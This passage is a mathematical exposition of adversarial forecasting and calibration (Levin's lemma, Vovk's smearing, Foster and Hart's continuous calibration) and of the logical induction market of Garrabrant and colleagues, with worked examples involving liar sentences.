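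The opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2 forces these forecasts towards 1/2. If they stayed near 0.4, it would rain every time and the sceptic would get rich from the bump there. Near 1/2, it rains after every forecast just below 1/2 and never after those at or just above it, so a test with a sharp edge at 1/2 shows gaps of about 1/2 between the forecasts and the frequency of rain. No continuous test can separate the two groups, and Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who reads the forecasts with finite precision can't either.

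### Levin's lemma

If the weather can be rainy, snowy or dry, a forecast is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The sceptic now announces his gain for each combination of forecast and weather. His bets must be fair, meaning that his expected gain is never positive if the forecast is correct. The lemma is that if his gains vary continuously with the forecast, there is a forecast at which he gains nothing, whatever the weather.

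Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, traces this idea to a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin on tests of randomness, and says that Kakade and Foster, and a group including Takemura, later rediscovered it. Levin's proof uses the 1929 theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, which is related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Let F(rain) be the set of forecasts at which the sceptic gains nothing if it rains, and define F(snow) and F(dry) similarly. These sets are closed because the gains are continuous. The corner for certain rain lies in F(rain), since a bet that gained there would be unfair. Every forecast on the edge between rain and snow lies in F(rain) or F(snow), because if the sceptic gained in both rain and snow, his expected gain would be positive. By the same reasoning, every forecast in the triangle lies in at least one of the three sets. The 1929 theorem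 states that closed sets which cover a triangle, its edges and its corners in this way have a point in common. At that point the sceptic gains nothing, whatever the weather.

The argument works for any finite number of outcomes, and Vovk extends it to every compact space of outcomes. It doesn't require full continuity: a gain may be lower at one forecast than at the forecasts around it, but not higher. With two outcomes, the triangle becomes an interval and the intermediate value theorem is enough, as in the version with Takemura. In logical induction, a theory of probabilities for mathematical sentences, a similar argument shows that the market maker can set many prices together.

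### Smearing a sharp test

Vovk also derived random forecasts from the continuous theorem. Suppose the sceptic's test jumps. The forecaster covers the space of forecasts with small overlapping patches and picks one forecast cₛ to represent each patch. She gives each patch a weight fₛ(c) that varies continuously with c, is zero outside the patch, and adds up to 1 over all patches. She then replaces the sceptic's gain at c by the weighted average of his gains at the representatives,

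Σ fₛ(c) · (gain at cₛ).

This smeared test is continuous. It may be slightly unfair, because a bet that is fair at cₛ is only nearly fair at c, but smaller patches make the unfairness arbitrarily small. Levin's lemma therefore gives a forecast c\* at which the smeared gain is at most slightly positive, whatever the weather.

Although the sceptic did not offer the smeared test, the forecaster can still use c\*. She draws one of the representatives at random, with probability fₛ(c\*) for each, instead of announcing c\* itself. The sum above is then the sceptic's expected gain from the original, sharp test.

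In the example with the jump at 0.5, suppose the representatives are 0.01 apart and the weights fall linearly between neighbours. The smeared stake then falls from 6 at 0.49 to −3 at 0.5, crossing zero at about 0.4967. This is two thirds of the way from 0.49 to 0.5, so she says 0.49 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. If it rains, the sceptic expects to gain (1/3) × 6 × 0.51 − (2/3) × 3 × 0.5 = 0.02. If it stays dry, he also expects to gain 0.02. If she had announced a single number, he could have gained 1.5. The same calculation on the line between 0.4 and 0.5 gives the probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 that Foster and Hart's method of neighbouring forecasts prescribed for that record.

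Vovk proves that the forecaster never needs more possible draws than there are outcomes, and that these draws can always lie as close together as she wishes. He also checks the random number generator by letting her bet that her draws are not random. His strategy ensures that if the sceptic gets rich, she does too, so the sceptic's success is evidence against the generator rather than against her. As with Foster and Vohra's forecasts, the guarantee holds only if the opponent chooses the weather without seeing the draw.

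### Weak, smooth and continuous calibration

Three definitions of calibration replace sharp bins with continuous weights. Kakade and Foster introduced weak calibration in 2004. It gives each day a weight w(c) between 0 and 1 that depends on the forecast c, and averages w(c)(a − c) over all days, where a is the outcome. The forecasts are weakly calibrated if this average becomes small simultaneously for all weight functions whose slope stays below a fixed limit. Foster and Hart's smooth calibration, from 2018, is closer to the ordinary score. For each forecast x that the forecaster has used, it takes a weighted average of the errors on days with forecasts near x. It then averages the sizes of these weighted averages according to how often the forecaster said x.

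Their later notion, continuous calibration, uses soft bins, which divide each day among bins in shares that vary continuously with the forecast and add up to 1. With bins centred on 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a day with a forecast of 0.46 could count 0.4 towards the bin at 0.4 and 0.6 towards the bin at 0.5. A forecaster is continuously calibrated if the average error tends to zero for every system of soft bins. Foster and Hart show that such a forecaster is also weakly and smoothly calibrated, whatever the limit on the slope.

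Ji and Gu define the smooth calibration error as the largest value of Σ f(c)(a − c) over all functions f between −1 and 1 with slope at most 1, where c is the forecast and a is the outcome (1 or 0). This is close to what Kakade and Foster call weak calibration. Suppose that for a million days a forecaster alternates between giving rain a probability of 0.4999, always followed by rain, and 0.5, always followed by dry weather. With a separate bin for each value, her total error is about 500,000. The smooth error is at most 75, because f can differ by at most 0.0001 between the two forecasts and so the errors nearly cancel.

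Foster and Hart give a short deterministic procedure for soft bins. Let wᵢ(c) be the share of a forecast c that counts towards bin i, let Gᵢ be the total of wᵢ(c)(a − c) over past days, and let Q be the sum of the squares of these totals. A new forecast c and outcome a change Q by

2(Σ Gᵢwᵢ(c))(a − c) + Σ wᵢ(c)²(a − c)².

The second term is at most 1, since the shares add up to 1. The sum in the first bracket is a continuous function of c, so the forecaster can treat it as the sceptic's stake and choose c as in the betting game. The first term is then zero or negative whatever the weather, so Q is at most T after T days. With I bins, the average error is at most √(I/T), which for eleven bins is at most about 0.033 after ten thousand days. Foster and Hart handle every system of soft bins with one procedure by using a countable list of continuous functions that approximates all the others.

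### When the opponent sees the forecast

The bound on Q holds for both possible outcomes, so an opponent gains no advantage from seeing c before he chooses a. He could have worked out c from the record anyway. Random forecasts lack this protection because they limit only the expected change. Foster and Hart compare the two cases to a zero-sum game, where a player can safely reveal his move if his best strategy is a single move, but must hide it if his best strategy is to randomize.

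A pollster can therefore publish continuously calibrated forecasts even though they move votes. Suppose he forecasts a long series of elections in which publishing a share c always leads to an actual share R(c), where R is continuous. If R(c) is well above c at some forecast, it is also above c at all nearby forecasts, so the errors there have the same sign and can't cancel. A calibrated pollster can make such forecasts only a vanishing fraction of the time, so almost all his forecasts end up close to fixed points of R, even if he doesn't know R. This works even where publishing the last result each time would overshoot forever. That method alternated between 0 and 1 in the version of the liar that replaces the jump at 0.8 with a steep line of width 0.1, but over a long series of such events, almost all of a continuously calibrated reasoner's forecasts would be near the fixed point, 0.773.

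Foster and Hart prove the corresponding result for games. All players see the same deterministic forecast of everyone's play, and each chooses a nearly best reply that varies continuously with the forecast. They then play an approximate Nash equilibrium in almost every round, meaning that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs. If the players instead reply to random forecasts with ordinary calibration, the guarantee covers only their average play. That average approaches a correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition that allows the players' choices to depend on one another.

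### Fixed points and minimax

Foster and Hart call their general method of offsetting old errors with new ones forecast hedging. With more than two outcomes, forecasts and errors are vectors, and the hedging condition becomes

φ(c) · (a − c) ≤ 0 for every outcome a,

where φ(c) is the total of past errors, weighted towards forecasts near c.

If φ is continuous, a single forecast c satisfies this condition exactly. The proof uses the map that sends each c to the point nearest to c + φ(c) in the set of possible forecasts. This map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point. At the fixed point, either φ(c) is zero or it points straight out of the set, so no outcome lies in its direction from c. Foster and Hart also derive Brouwer's theorem from this result, so any proof that such a forecast always exists also proves Brouwer's theorem.

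With sharp bins, φ is not continuous, and there may be no such c. Foster and Hart then restrict the forecasts to a fine grid and use the minimax theorem, as Hart did, to show that the forecaster can randomize her forecast so that the condition nearly holds on average, whatever the outcome. Alternatively, she can interpolate φ between the grid points, find a fixed point of the smoothed version, and randomize among grid points close to it. This is similar to Vovk's smearing and gives nearly deterministic forecasts. With only two outcomes, the fixed-point and minimax arguments both reduce to the intermediate value theorem.

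### The rate for smooth calibration

Ji and Gu settled, up to a constant factor, how fast the smooth error can grow. In their protocol, the forecaster and the adversary move at the same time each day, so the adversary may know all earlier forecasts and outcomes but not that day's forecast. Ji and Gu proved that the adversary can force any forecaster, random or not, to have an expected total error of at least (9/155)√T after T days. This holds even if he must fix all the weather in advance, provided he knows the forecaster's method.

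The bound matches an upper limit of order √T that Qiao and Zheng proved in 2024. A year later, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave an explicit deterministic forecaster whose forecasts are always within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence. Since that guarantee holds for every weather sequence, √T is also the right order when the adversary sees the forecast. For a million days, the two results place the smallest error a forecaster can guarantee between 58 and about 4,000.

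Deciding the weather by tossing a fair coin is not enough to prove the lower bound. A forecaster who always says 1/2 would have an error of order √T, but Qiao and Zheng showed that she can do much better by adjusting her forecasts slightly to offset earlier errors. Their own adversary forced an error of only about T^(1/3). Ji and Gu's adversary penalizes these adjustments. He keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, and when it is positive he raises the chance of rain above 1/2. To bring the total down, the forecaster must then forecast above that chance. This makes her high forecasts too high and, by symmetry, her low ones too low. A test that weights each day by 1/2 − c detects these errors. If she lets the total reach √T/3 in size, he makes it rain every day from then on (or never, if the total is negative), so that she can't reduce it. Ji and Gu credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI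 model, with part of the proof ideas, and say that they checked the details themselves.

### The cost of computing a fixed point

Halving an interval finds the forecast quickly when there are two outcomes, but there is probably no efficient method when there are many. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) considers d possible outcomes and soft bins of width ε. Suppose some algorithm achieved an average error of ε^c, for a constant c > 0 and every ε, in a total running time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Then a randomized algorithm could compute approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time. Such algorithms could then solve every problem in the class PPAD, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

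The proof uses the forecaster to solve a two-player game. The forecaster predicts both players' moves, and the players respond to each forecast with a smoothed best reply. If the forecasts are calibrated, a typical forecast must be close to the response it produces, so picking a day at random gives an approximate equilibrium with probability above 1/2. The theorem assumes d > 2 and ε < 1/d³, and requires the forecaster to handle d² outcomes, one for each pair of moves.

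The result concerns worst-case total computing time over all rounds, and it depends on the unproved belief about PPAD. It does not apply to rain forecasts, where the number of outcomes stays at two. Hazan and Kakade left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for ordinary calibration with many outcomes. The minimax method needs only linear programming, which runs in time polynomial in the number of grid points, but that number grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

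### Acting on a sharp threshold

Continuous tests can miss errors that hurt someone who acts on an exact threshold. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by having no umbrella in the rain. If he knows the true chance of rain, he should carry the umbrella when that chance is at least 0.1.

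Suppose an opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.1, and a man carries his umbrella only when the forecast is at least 0.1. Continuously calibrated forecasts then approach 0.1, and it rains on about one day in ten, always when he has left his umbrella at home. He loses 0.9 on each rainy day and 0.1 for carrying the umbrella on each dry day, an average of about 0.18. If he ignored the forecasts and always carried the umbrella, he would lose only about 0.09. Forecasts that pass every continuous test can therefore leave him worse off than having no forecasts. Rounding them would not help, because the opponent could respond to the rounded forecasts instead.

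Foster and Hart reply that someone near his threshold is almost indifferent between the two actions and can afford to switch gradually. Suppose he carries the umbrella with a probability r(c) that rises in a straight line from 0 at a forecast of 0.09 to 1 at 0.11. His expected loss on a day with outcome a is

0.1r(c) + 0.9a − r(c)a.

The weather affects his loss only through the terms a and r(c)a, whose weights are continuous in c. Continuous calibration therefore makes his long-run average loss the same as if each forecast were the true chance of rain. At a chance c, the two actions differ in expected loss by |c − 0.1|, which is at most 0.01 where he randomizes, so switching gradually adds at most 0.01 a day to his expected loss. Against the opponent above, his average loss falls from 0.18 to 0.09. A narrower range would reduce this added loss further, but the errors would take longer to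 average out.

I find this reply convincing for people who can randomize in private. It fails if the opponent can see whether they are carrying an umbrella before choosing the weather. People who must use a sharp threshold, perhaps because a law sets it, need random forecasts instead, which protect them only if the weather can't depend on the forecast drawn.

Gopalan and Hu want a measure of calibration error to have four properties. It should at least approximately preserve the usefulness of forecasts for decisions, be efficient to compute, change little when the forecasts change little, and extend beyond yes-or-no events. They judge that smooth calibration has the first three and that no known measure has all four.

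## Continuous traders in logical induction

Mathematical claims can stay open for centuries, but ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about them, because it requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The paper's weaker requirement is that nobody with limited computing time should be able to get rich by betting against the reasoner.

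### A market in sentences

Every sentence has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. This price is her probability that the sentence is true, and she must buy and sell shares at that price. The prices must be rational numbers that a computer program can produce. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences over time. On day n, the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

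A trader's holdings have no definite value until the prover settles the sentences in them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false that agrees with the sentences proved so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

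Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the largest loss that looked possible before then is $9.50. From then on he gains 50 cents a day forever, so he exploits the market. He can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose he buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, and the prover then shows that at least one is true without ever settling which. He has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

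A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if a program writes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that takes prices, including that day's, and gives the number of shares to buy or sell.

### What the formula may contain

The formula can use any rational number and the price of any sentence on any day up to the present. It can add these values, multiply them, take the larger of two, or take a "safe" reciprocal, 1/max(1, x), whose denominator never falls below 1. These operations also give subtraction, minimums and absolute values. All of them are continuous, so the number of shares never jumps as prices move.

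A trader therefore can't write "buy one share if the price is above 0.7". The nearest he can come is a continuous threshold indicator such as

min(1, max(0, (x − 0.7)/δ)),

where x is the price. It is 0 for prices up to 0.7 and rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.7 + δ.

This restriction is needed because today's prices depend on today's trades, which depend on today's prices. Let χ be the liar sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents, and suppose a trader could buy one share of χ when its price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. This trader would gain at least 50 cents at every price, so no price would clear the market. Continuity prevents this, as it did when a sceptic bet against the forecaster.

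*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, attributes the escape from paradox to probabilistic beliefs. That can't be the whole explanation, because χ is itself a sentence about a probability, and no probability is correct for it.

### The Fixed Point Lemma

The lemma shows that for any single strategy, there are prices at which the strategy gains nothing in any world, including worlds that contradict themselves or the list of proven sentences.

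Suppose the strategy trades in k sentences. Let v be a list of their prices, and let tᵢ(v) be the number of shares of sentence i that the strategy buys at those prices, with a negative number for a sale. All other sentences get the price 0. Define a map F on price lists by

F(v)ᵢ = max(0, min(1, vᵢ + tᵢ(v))).

It raises the price of whatever the trader buys, lowers the price of whatever the trader sells, and clips each price to the interval from 0 to 1.

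1. The possible price lists form a k-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex. Because of the clipping, F sends the cube to itself.
2. Each tᵢ is continuous in today's prices, so F is continuous. Earlier prices are fixed numbers by now, so the proof would still work if the trader responded to them with sudden jumps.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, F(v) = v for some price list v.
4. If the trader buys sentence i at these prices, then vᵢ + tᵢ(v) is greater than vᵢ. Clipping can bring it back to vᵢ only if vᵢ is 1. In the same way, he sells only sentences whose price is 0.
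5. In a world where wᵢ is 1 if sentence i is true and 0 if it is false, his gain is the sum of tᵢ(v)(wᵢ − vᵢ). A share bought for a dollar can't be worth more than a dollar, and a share sold for nothing can't be worth less than nothing. No term is positive, so he gains nothing.

F adds a price to a number of shares, which makes no economic sense, but the proof uses only the direction in which each price moves. When the market prices only one sentence, the lemma is the earlier theorem that a forecaster can always defeat a sceptic whose stake varies continuously with the forecast.

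Suppose a trader buys 5(0.5 − p) shares of one sentence when its price is p. Then F(p) is 2.5 − 4p, clipped to [0, 1]. F is 1 for prices up to 0.375 and 0 for prices from 0.625 upwards. Between them it falls in a straight line and crosses the diagonal at 0.5, where the trader buys nothing. If the sentence is χ and the price is 0.4, χ is true, and the trader buys half a share and gains 30 cents. At 0.5, χ is false, but the trader holds no shares, so it neither gains nor loses.

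A trader might buy one share when the price p is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. F then clips p + 1 to 1 in the first case and p − 1 to 0 in the second, so it is the jump map with threshold 1/2, which has no fixed point.

With two sentences there can be many fixed points. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation, "not not φ". It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with the number equal to the difference in price. If the prices are 0.3 and 0.8, the trader buys half a share of the first and sells half a share of the second, so F sends (0.3, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.3). In general F swaps the two prices, so every pair of equal prices is a fixed point. The trader can force the two prices to be equal without knowing anything about φ, but it can't influence what that shared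 price is.

The lemma doesn't guarantee that prices are accurate. If a trader buys a share of "1 + 1 = 3" at every price, the only fixed point is a price of 1. At that price he loses a dollar a day, which the lemma allows, and the market assigns probability 1 to a false statement. The market can correct this price only if it also responds to better traders.

### Rational prices and the cost of finding them

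A fixed point may be irrational, but the market must publish rational prices. For example, a trader that buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p stops trading only at 1/√2, or about 0.7071. On day n, the market maker, the program that sets the prices, therefore accepts any list of rational prices at which the trader's strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Rational prices close enough to the fixed point always qualify, because the gain in each world varies continuously with the prices and is zero or less at the fixed point. In the example, at a price of 0.707 the trader buys about 0.0003 shares and can gain about 0.00009 dollars. This is within the limit through day 13, after which the market maker needs a price with more decimal places.

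The allowances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than 1, so the trader gains less than a dollar in total, however long he trades. He therefore doesn't exploit the market.

The market maker finds its prices by brute force, going through all finite lists of rational prices in some order and stopping at the first one that passes. To check a list, it only has to compute the trader's gain in the trader's best world. Since contradictory worlds count, this is the world in which every sentence the trader buys is true and every sentence it sells is false. The search can still take very long. If a strategy trades in 20 sentences and the market maker tries only whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists, and later days require finer prices.

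Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. They give no running time for it because that depends on the order in which the program lists traders and rational numbers. They do prove that, for any logical inductor, no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Such a function would give a mechanical test of which sentences are provable, and no such test exists for theories of this kind.

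### One market against all efficient traders

The Fixed Point Lemma applies however long a program took to write the strategy. The limit on traders' computing time allows a single market to face all of them.

Constructing the market requires a list of all efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n they run each program for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if it hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, they count it as making no trade. Every efficient trader appears on this list, and every entry produces a strategy in finite time. No program could make such a list of all computable traders, because it would have to determine which programs always finish.

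On day n the market trades against the first n traders on the list together. Adding up their orders would not work. Suppose one trader buys a share of "1 + 1 = 3" at every price, while another sells one at every price. Their orders cancel, so every price is a fixed point, including 50 cents. At that price the seller keeps making money, but the buyer loses the same amount, so their combined holdings gain nothing.

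Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by giving each trader a budget. If a trader's order could lose twice as much as he has left in some plausible world, they halve it, and in general they multiply it by

1/max(1, possible loss/money left),

using the smallest such factor over all plausible worlds. This is where the construction needs the safe reciprocal, which keeps the reduced order continuous in today's prices. They enter every trader with every whole-number budget b, and give trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together these accounts form a fund that can never lose more than the sum of b·2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which is $2. In the example, the foolish buyer's accounts run out of money one after another, and the seller's orders then push the price down.

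The market maker sets each day's prices against this fund, so the fund never gains as much as a dollar. If trader k's account with budget b gained G dollars in some plausible world, the fund would have at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇG − 2 dollars there. This must be less than 1, so G is less than 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. No account can gain without limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market. But the bound can be large, such as $98,304 for the tenth trader with a budget of $5. The guarantee therefore concerns the long run, and a trader far down the list may profit for a long time.

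The limit on computing time also keeps traders from getting around the continuity restriction. Suppose a trader's program had enough time to calculate today's price of χ before writing its strategy. It could then write "buy one share" if the price was below 50 cents, and "sell one share" otherwise. Each order is constant, and therefore continuous, but together they follow the forbidden sharp rule. If χ is a new liar sentence each day, and the trader waits for the prover to settle each bet before making the next, he risks at most a dollar and gains at least 50 cents each time. So for any computable market, there is a slow trader who can exploit it, provided the prover's theory can describe computations. It also follows that no logical inductor can calculate its own prices for these liar sentences in polynomial time, since this trader would then count as efficient.

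### Prices of liar sentences

Let p be a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. The Paradox Resistance theorem states that in any logical inductor, the price of χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows.

To see why, suppose that the price was below p − ε on infinitely many days, for some positive ε. A trader could then use a continuous threshold indicator of width 1/n to decide how much to buy on day n. It buys one share of χₙ if the price is p − 1/n or less, none if the price is p or more, and a fraction of a share in between. With p = 0.8, on day 100 it buys a full share at 0.79 and half a share at 0.795. It only buys when the price is below p, which makes χₙ true, so it can't lose. Once 1/n is smaller than ε, it buys a full share every day the price is below p − ε, and gains more than 1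 − p on each. The prover may take a long time to confirm that χₙ is true, so the trader limits how much it has invested in unsettled sentences. Its gains still grow without limit, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor. Similarly, a trader that sells above p rules out prices that stay too high.

Both traders become more sensitive to the price every day, but the argument doesn't require this. A trader who buys p − x shares at each price x below p also never loses. If the price were below p − ε on infinitely many days, this trader would buy more than ε shares on each of those days and make unlimited gains. The prices would therefore converge to p even if all traders had to obey one fixed limit on how steeply their orders vary with prices.

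Each χₙ is true or false depending on its price on day n, and the theorem concerns only that day's price. Even if that price is near p, the prover can eventually calculate it and work out whether χₙ is true. Traders then push the price of χₙ towards 1 or 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with a person whose friend can read her beliefs with a precise brain scanner. He asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, she will assign a probability below 80% to this same claim. Confidence either way would make her wrong, as with any liar sentence. As ten o'clock approaches, her probability settles so close to 80% that she can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

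### Is continuity only there to make the proof work?

Garrabrant and colleagues say they required continuity for "precisely this purpose", so that they could use Brouwer's theorem. The requirement excludes exactly the traders who would beat their market on liar sentences. A critic could object to this, but those traders would beat every other computable market as well. If they counted, none of these markets could be a logical inductor, however good its prices were on other sentences, and the definition would no longer separate good reasoners from bad ones. This is a strong reason to exclude sharp rules, though it doesn't show that continuity is the only way to do so. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that "something like continuity" is necessary if a market is to have accurate beliefs about itself.

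*Logical Induction* also interprets continuity as meaning that traders see prices only to finite precision, so that for some small ε a shift of ε in the prices doesn't affect a trader's behaviour. Taken literally, this is wrong even for the trader who buys 5(0.5 − p) shares, because he buys 0.05 fewer shares for every cent the price rises. But the change in a continuous trader's order can be made as small as we like by making the error in reading the price small enough. Random errors in reading the price would also make a sharp rule continuous on average, just as a noisy instrument did for the liar sentence.

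A more principled argument comes from the theory of computation with real numbers. Suppose a program can learn a number only by asking for ever closer approximations, and must give the same result whichever valid approximations it receives. Any function it computes this way is continuous, by a standard theorem. If prices could be arbitrary real numbers and traders had to learn them this way, continuity would not need a separate rule.

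The prices in this market, however, are rational numbers that the reasoner writes out in full, and comparing a fraction with 1/2 is easy. The permitted formulas can also be extremely sensitive to price. A formula can square 2 nine times in succession to get 2⁵¹² and use that as the slope of a threshold indicator, making the indicator's width about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, far below what any instrument could measure. Finite precision therefore describes the market's rules better than what its traders can observe. Traders must submit their formulas before the price exists, and they can only use formulas for which a price can be found.

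### Looser rules for traders

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, but don't work out, the idea that a trader could submit a set of acceptable orders for each price instead of a single order. *Market Logic I*, an online essay that sketches a similar market without assuming classical logic, uses this idea. Its strategies are set-valued maps of the kind Kakutani's theorem covers. A trader can then switch abruptly from buying below 3 cents to selling above 3 cents, as long as he accepts any order between the buy order and the sell order at exactly 3 cents.

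For χ, this trader buys one share below 50 cents, sells one above, and lets the market maker choose the order at exactly 50 cents. The market maker sets the price at 50 cents and chooses an order of zero. At that price χ is false, so selling it would be profitable, but the trader can't insist on a sale.

This solution requires the market to hit the threshold exactly. Consider a liar sentence that is true when twice the square of its price is below 1, so that the threshold is 1/√2. Rational prices never equal this threshold, so if all prices are rational, the trader's order is never open and his rule is as discontinuous as the forbidden one. Below the threshold he buys a true sentence and gains at least 29 cents, and above it he sells a false one and gains at least 70 cents. By waiting for each bet to settle, he could exploit any market with rational prices. A computable version of this market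 would therefore have to represent irrational prices exactly or apply each trader's rule with a small tolerance, which would bring finite precision back. *Market Logic I* leaves this problem open because it doesn't define a computable market. Continuous traders avoid the problem because a price slightly off the fixed point allows them only a slight gain.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention another variant, in which traders see random truth values instead of prices. A sentence with a price of 0.4 comes up true in each draw with probability 40%. Suppose a trader looks at three independent draws for a sentence, buys one share if at most one comes up true, and sells one otherwise. If the price is x, it buys with probability (1 − x)³ + 3x(1 − x)². On average, it buys about 0.3 shares at a price of 0.4, nothing at 0.5, and sells about 0.3 at 0.6. The trader switches abruptly from buying to selling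 when a second draw comes up true, but its average order is continuous in the price. With more draws, the average order would be steeper but still continuous. Because the trades are random, the guarantee has to be probabilistic too, and Garrabrant and colleagues propose requiring that, with probability 1, none of these traders exploits the market.

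## Calibration of a logical inductor on liar sentences

Let χₙ again be the liar sentence for day n, now with a threshold of 1/2. A fixed program computes the logical inductor's prices, and whether χₙ is true depends on its price on day n. The sequence therefore plays the same role as the opponent who uses the threshold rule against a deterministic forecaster and sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

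The impossibility proof therefore applies, so if every distinct price has its own bin, the market's calibration score on these sentences is at least 1/2 after every day. The score tends to this minimum because the price of χₙ converges to 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that every logical inductor is calibrated in another sense that uses continuous weights instead of sharp bins.

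### Sharp bins and continuous windows

The weights come from the continuous threshold indicator that traders use,

Ind_δ(x > y) = min(1, max(0, (x − y)/δ)),

and from its mirror image, Ind_δ(x < y). A window between a and b uses the smaller of Ind_δ(x > a) and Ind_δ(x < b). With a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, the weight rises from 0 at a price of 0.4 to 1 at 0.45, stays there until 0.55, and falls back to 0 at 0.6.

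Suppose that on ten successive days the liar sentences have the prices 0.495, 0.505, 0.504, 0.496, 0.503, 0.497, 0.498, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.499. The five sentences priced below 0.5 are true and the other five are false. Four tests of the same record give these results:

| Test | Total weight | Average price | Frequency of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bin below 0.5 | 5 | 0.497 | 1 |
| Sharp bin from 0.5 upwards | 5 | 0.503 | 0 |
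| Window from 0.4 to 0.6, δ = 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Window from 0.4 to 0.5, δ = 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.496 | 1 |

The sharp bins have errors of about 1/2, while the wide window has none. The last window is also continuous, but it too gives a frequency of 1 because it includes only prices below 0.5. Its total weight is small, however, since a price of 0.499 gets a weight of only 0.02. The calibration theorem depends on this difference in weight.

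### Calibration and unbiasedness

The theorem, called Recurring Calibration, concerns any sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write down in time polynomial in n, provided that the theory can prove or refute each one. The liar sentences qualify, because a long enough calculation of the price on day n settles χₙ. Choose a window between two rational numbers a and b, with widths δₙ that a program can also compute in polynomial time. Let wₙ be the weight that the window gives to the price of φₙ on day n, and let tₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. If the weights add up to infinity, then the weighted frequency of truth,

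Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

has a limit point between a and b, inclusive. If the frequency converges, it converges to a value in that range.

A limit point of a sequence is a value with infinitely many terms of the sequence within any given distance of it, however small. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has limit points at 0 and 1 but converges to neither. So the theorem allows the frequency to be far from the price for long stretches, as long as it keeps coming back near the price.

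A reasoner can cheat on calibration. If too few of her 80% claims come true, she can give 80% to some claims that she is sure of and so raise the frequency. A second theorem, Recurring Unbiasedness, rules out such tricks whenever a formula of the kind that traders use can pick out the claims in question. It allows any weights between 0 and 1 that such a formula can produce from the prices, as long as they add up to infinity. The bias,

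Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where Pᵢ(φᵢ) is the price of φᵢ on day i, then has 0 as a limit point, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

To see why, suppose prices were too low and the bias stayed below −2ε from some day onwards. A trader could start on any later day, buy a small amount of each sentence in proportion to its weight, and stop after buying one share in total. If his purchases are small enough, the days before he started hardly affect the comparison, and he gains at least ε. He would exploit the market by repeating this bet. The bias therefore can't stay below zero by a fixed amount or, by the same argument, above it. Each new day moves the average less than the one before, because the total weight keeps growing. So the bias can't keep crossing zero by large jumps, and it must come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

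If every liar sentence has weight 1 and the threshold is 1/2, the average price tends to 1/2, so the share of true sentences has a limit point at 1/2. With a threshold of 0.8, the limit point is 0.8. The price must then be just below the threshold about four times as often as it is at or above it, at least on the days when the share of true sentences is near 0.8.

### Why the frequency may keep swinging

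Garrabrant and colleagues use digits of π to show why they can't promise convergence for every sequence. They group sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster state that the same digit of π is even, and the digits are too far out to compute in time. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 1/2.

When a cluster ends, it makes up at least 90% of all the sentences so far, so the frequency of true sentences is at least 0.9 if the cluster's digit is even and at most 0.1 if it is odd. The reasoner therefore looks very badly calibrated at the end of every cluster, although she gave the right probabilities throughout. She looks well calibrated only when the frequency passes through 1/2.

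Checking her probability for each sentence given the truth values of all the earlier ones would be a poor substitute, because n − 1 earlier sentences have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that small errors in so many conditional probabilities would make the result useless for judging her probability for the sentence itself.

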